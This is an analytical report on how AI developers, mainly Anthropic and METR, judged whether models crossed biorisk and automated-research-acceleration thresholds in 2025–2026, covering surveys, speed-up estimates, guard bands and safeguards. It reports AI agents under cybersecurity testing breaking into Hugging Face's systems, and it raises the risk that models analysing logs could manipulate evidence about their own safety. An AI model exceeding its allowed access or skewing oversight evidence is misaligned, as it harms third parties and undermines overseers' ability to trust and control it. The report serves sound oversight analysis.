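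Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) accepts that a written plan is an imperfect stand-in for a real attack, but argues that the Opus 4 trial at least made it plausible that a model could help a non-expert more than the internet does. This is a reasonable defence of adding safeguards, which requires only a plausible risk. It doesn't support decisions to clear a model, which the criticism of written plans weakens most.

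Opinions also differ on how much credit a precautionary label deserves, since it protects people only if the safeguards behind it are strong. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the same release, objected that OpenAI had not made clear whether it had the security controls that go with the label, and that outsiders could hardly check a claim that it did.

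### Has later evidence shown a miss or a false alarm?

Astra is the clearest case. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and within a month further tests led it to conclude that the model had. By OpenAI's own later judgement, the early warning was correct. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was later cleared, but by its own developer, which would otherwise have had to keep the safeguards and which published its conclusion without the analysis.

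For Opus 4, the best later evidence is the Active Site trial, in which novices with the leading models of mid-2025 completed the laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them. Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no sign of uplift, although everyone did surprisingly well. These results make it more likely that the Opus 4 decision was a false alarm, but they don't prove it. The larger trial's results are still compatible with a doubling of a low success rate, and Anthropic set its threshold at significant help without giving a figure.

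Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026, which shows that it came to need the protections, but not that it needed them in May 2025. If the alarm was false, Anthropic had the filters somewhat too early, but it gained experience running them before the evidence became stronger.

Missed thresholds are harder to find. The closest thing to one in these cases happened during a cybersecurity evaluation before Astra's release, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented this. The break-in shows that a model can do harm before release, when safeguards designed for customers are not yet running. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had put a model in the wrong category, because a single intrusion falls short of OpenAI's definition of Critical.

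Waiting to see whether an attack happens doesn't tell developers much about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cleared model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would lead to an attack in 1% of years. After a year without an attack, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only to 49.7%. Effective safeguards make a year without an attack even less informative. Records of blocked requests don't help much either, because they show that people asked for dangerous help but not whether the answers would have worked.

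A developer can learn more by retesting the old model in a controlled setting, with its safeguards removed and with better tools and harder tasks. Anthropic did a little of this when Deloitte regraded the Sonnet 3.7 trial with an updated rubric and put that model's uplift at 1.53×. A full retest of Sonnet 4 would show whether Anthropic was right to clear it on a trial of about ten people per group.

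## How did Anthropic judge a research speed-up measured just below its threshold?

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic spent months unsure whether it had crossed its threshold for automated research. The threshold concerns how fast the company's own models improve. This should be easier to measure than how much a model helps with weapons, because Anthropic can compare years of its own test scores.

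### What has to double?

If AI models do much of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to prepare for what it can do. Anthropic's policy describes two ways of reaching the threshold. A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or Anthropic could observe or expect a "dramatic acceleration", in which capabilities improve at twice the earlier pace.

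The earlier pace is either the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from computing power and threefold from better methods, so two years' progress is 81-fold growth. If computing power still grows only threefold in that one year, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which would normally take three years of improvement in methods.

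Researchers' productivity has to rise by more than that, because they need computing power as well as time to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. On that assumption, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic is ten times, because faster researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner.

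Productivity figures can therefore be large while the pace of progress is still well short of doubling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling output is far from enough to double the pace of progress.

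Staff's own estimates were higher, averaging about a 12-fold speed-up from the best internal model in informal polls in October (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An earlier staff survey had produced a fourfold figure, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called very unlikely to be real.

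### A survey of 16 people

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

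Five of the 16 gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

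The wording of the lowest answer was a more serious problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that someone who chose it could have meant any probability from 0% to 50%. By the cost rule, a developer that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm needs to know whether the probability is above 5%, which could not be determined from this survey. Sixteen people who each put the probability at 40% would have produced the same reassuring result as 16 who put it at 1%. METR suggested adding a "<1%" option or letting people write in any percentage.

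Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although METR saw only summaries of the exchanges. But checking only those answers creates a bias toward finding less risk, even if every conversation is fair. Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models, and the developer repeats it only when it flags a model. If the developer acts only when a second, independent run also flags the model, it will miss 36% of dangerous models. Anthropic could have reduced this bias by also questioning some of the 11 respondents who had given the reassuring answer.

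The safety level under assessment was in the survey's title, and staff read in the opening line that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do.

The small sample mattered less than any error that most of the staff shared. Five in 16 is 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 59%. A larger survey would have narrowed that interval but would not have corrected a shared error. METR doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because of its own trials with software developers. In one trial from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR (2026)).

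METR also objected that progress could speed up dramatically before a model could completely replace anybody. For example, people could still choose the direction of research while AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments much faster. The doubling test would detect this speed-up, which a survey about replacing an entry-level researcher could miss.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating any important field. Most of that public use came after Anthropic had made its decision. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic's decision was probably right, but its survey was too crude to have revealed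 a mistake.

### Just under two

METR had recommended that Anthropic look for leading indicators, such as the efficiency of its training methods, which can show that research is speeding up before there is a new model to test. Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, used indicators of this kind and covered models up to July 15.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. It was also less confident than before that it was still below the threshold, according to SiliconANGLE. METR was able to read the private version. Brinsa reports that this version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

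METR used one of the leading indicators in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold of 2. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely, so this figure does not show that Anthropic was below the threshold. If the error was as large as the one METR later found in benchmark scores, and there was no other reason to expect a higher or lower value, there would be a 46% chance that the true speed-up was above 2.

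"Less than 2" described the estimate correctly but omitted how close it was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and Currie's advice to chemists about low readings supports that view.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

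A developer can think a crossing unlikely and still be far from ruling it out. Suppose that, before measuring, it expected a speed-up of about 1.5 and saw a two-in-three chance that the figure lay between 1.2 and 1.8. After measuring 1.97, it should estimate the true speed-up at about 1.8, with a one-in-six chance that it is above 2. By the cost rule, the developer should act on that chance if a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

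### What METR could measure from inside

METR also made its own measurement, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

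In August, Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make it much harder to believe that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace, as an outsider who looked only at public releases could argue.

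METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Basis of METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
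| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Scores including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include or what to assume about the spread of task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data cannot be used to choose among them.

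METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier results understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. The other is that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including those models would be misleading.

METR's baseline also differs from the policy's, which is Anthropic's fastest extended period of progress without much help from AI. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If the fastest period was 20% quicker than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 becomes about 1.6. But if AI was already helping a good deal in 2025, METR's baseline was too fast and the comparison understates AI's contribution.

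METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its very uncertain guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The exact share would matter little unless it was much lower, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up.

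Readers cannot check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that competitors could use. This is a serious concern, since details of how to speed up AI research could help rivals do the same. But Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on a question where METR's own team was not unanimous.

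### Where would a guard band put the trigger?

A speed-up is a ratio, so the guard band is easiest to calculate with logarithms. METR's 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, gives:

standard error = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.16

This is an error of about 17% in the speed-up. For a threshold of 2 and a 5% miss rate, the trigger is

trigger = 2 × e^(−1.645 × 0.16) = 1.54

| Miss rate at a true speed-up of 2 | Trigger | Chance that a true speed-up of 1.5 sets it off |
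|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 4% |
| 20% | 1.75 | 17% |
| 10% | 1.63 | 30% |
| 5% | 1.54 | 44% |
| 1% | 1.38 | 70% |

*Calculated from METR's interval, treating the logarithm of the measured speed-up as normally distributed.*

The calculation is approximate because the interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, even on a log scale. Using only the upper side gives a trigger of 1.44. Either way, a developer that wants to miss only 5% of true doublings has to act at a measured speed-up of about 1.5. If it waits until it measures 2, it will miss half of them.

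The measured speed-up of 1.9 is well above that trigger. It implies about a 37% chance that the true speed-up is at least 2, assuming no prior view about its size. A developer should act if it considers a miss at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

A trigger of 1.5 would also have been reached earlier, because the central estimate in Anthropic's private August report was already far above 1.5 about three months before the company declared the threshold met. Estimates from benchmark scores took longer to rise. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later card put it at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

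The alternatives from 1.1 to 2.9 come from different assumptions, not random error, so this guard band does not cover them. If the highest alternative is right, the main analysis was too low by a factor of about 1.5, and the trigger would have to fall to 1.01. A company whose progress had not sped up would then set it off about half the time. If the lowest alternative is right, the true speed-up was only 1.1, and even a trigger of 1.5 gave a false alarm. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which analysis it will use, because otherwise it could choose the one that gives the answer it wants.

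One argument for leaving the trigger at 2 is that it may already include a safety margin. METR calls the doubling an "early warning threshold" and judged that the July models' risk would be low even if they had crossed it. If a doubling of the pace is well short of the real danger, a guard band would add a second margin.

How much time that first margin gives is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though such extrapolations can easily be wrong. Even so, the safeguards Anthropic plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, which is slow, and most of them do not require the company to withhold a model. A late alarm could therefore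 do more harm than a false one, which favours the lower trigger.

### Declaring the threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions. In the first, dated October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, Anthropic added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, read METR's findings and the policy and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

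On November 10, Anthropic said in a further amendment that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

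The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model, whereas the filing concerns a pace of progress that includes models Anthropic has not finished. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", lets the company act on either, so Anthropic could have declared the threshold met in August if it already expected the speed-up to grow from just under 2.

Forecasts are useful here because benchmark scores are lagging indicators. Nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then the research behind it is months old. Suppose a developer measures its average progress over the past 12 months, and the true pace suddenly doubles:

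measured speed-up = 1 + months since the change / 12

The developer measures 1.25 after three months, 1.5 after six months, and 2 only after a full year, by which time two years' worth of ordinary progress has taken place. A trigger at 1.5 would cut the delay to six months even if the scores contained no random error.

METR reduced this problem by starting its measurement in October 2025, when the pace seemed to change. But the average since then would still understate the current pace if the pace kept rising. For example, if it rose steadily from the old rate over the year, an average of 1.9 would mean that it had reached 2.8 by the end. METR's data cannot show that the rise was steady, so 2.8 is only an illustration.

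A developer that acts on a forecast has more time to put safeguards in place before the models that need them arrive, but its estimate is less precise. If the forecast had an independent error of 25% on top of the 17% in METR's measurement, the trigger for a 5% miss rate would fall from 1.54 to about 1.3, and false alarms would become more common.

The decision also becomes harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them. A company that judges itself by unpublished expectations can declare a threshold met early, as Anthropic did, but it could also keep expecting to fall just short of it.

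Anthropic could reduce this problem without revealing its methods by recording the forecast with METR before the next model is finished and letting METR publish how accurate it was. The result would come within months, much sooner than a developer can learn whether it was right about a weapons threshold. But if Anthropic deliberately slowed its work in the meantime, a missed forecast would not show that the warning had been false.

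### What safeguards followed?

Anthropic did not announce a pause after the determination. In the filing, it wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold. It intends to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and models, an arrangement it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans to check its models' alignment systematically, and wants its own testers to find more ways round its safeguards than outside bug bounty participants do.

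These plans address a risk that Anthropic described in the filing, that people may lose sight of parts of the research process and find it hard to control as AI does more of the work. But if AI systems are analysing the logs, they may be helping to produce the evidence about their own safety. The policy's recommendations for the industry call for "very high evidentiary standards" at this threshold because models might manipulate the evidence.

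Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter than its own plans. It thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument should also cover malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. These are only recommendations, so Anthropic does not commit itself to following them by declaring the threshold met.

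The only firm requirement is outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, and it applies only if Anthropic concludes that a model in the report has crossed the threshold. The November determination rested on future models, and Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold, so it is unclear whether any current model triggers the requirement.

METR reviewed the August report anyway, but its findings appeared 16 weeks after July 15, the date the report covered. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. The policy asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, but at the same doubled pace Anthropic would still make two months' worth of progress in those 30 days.
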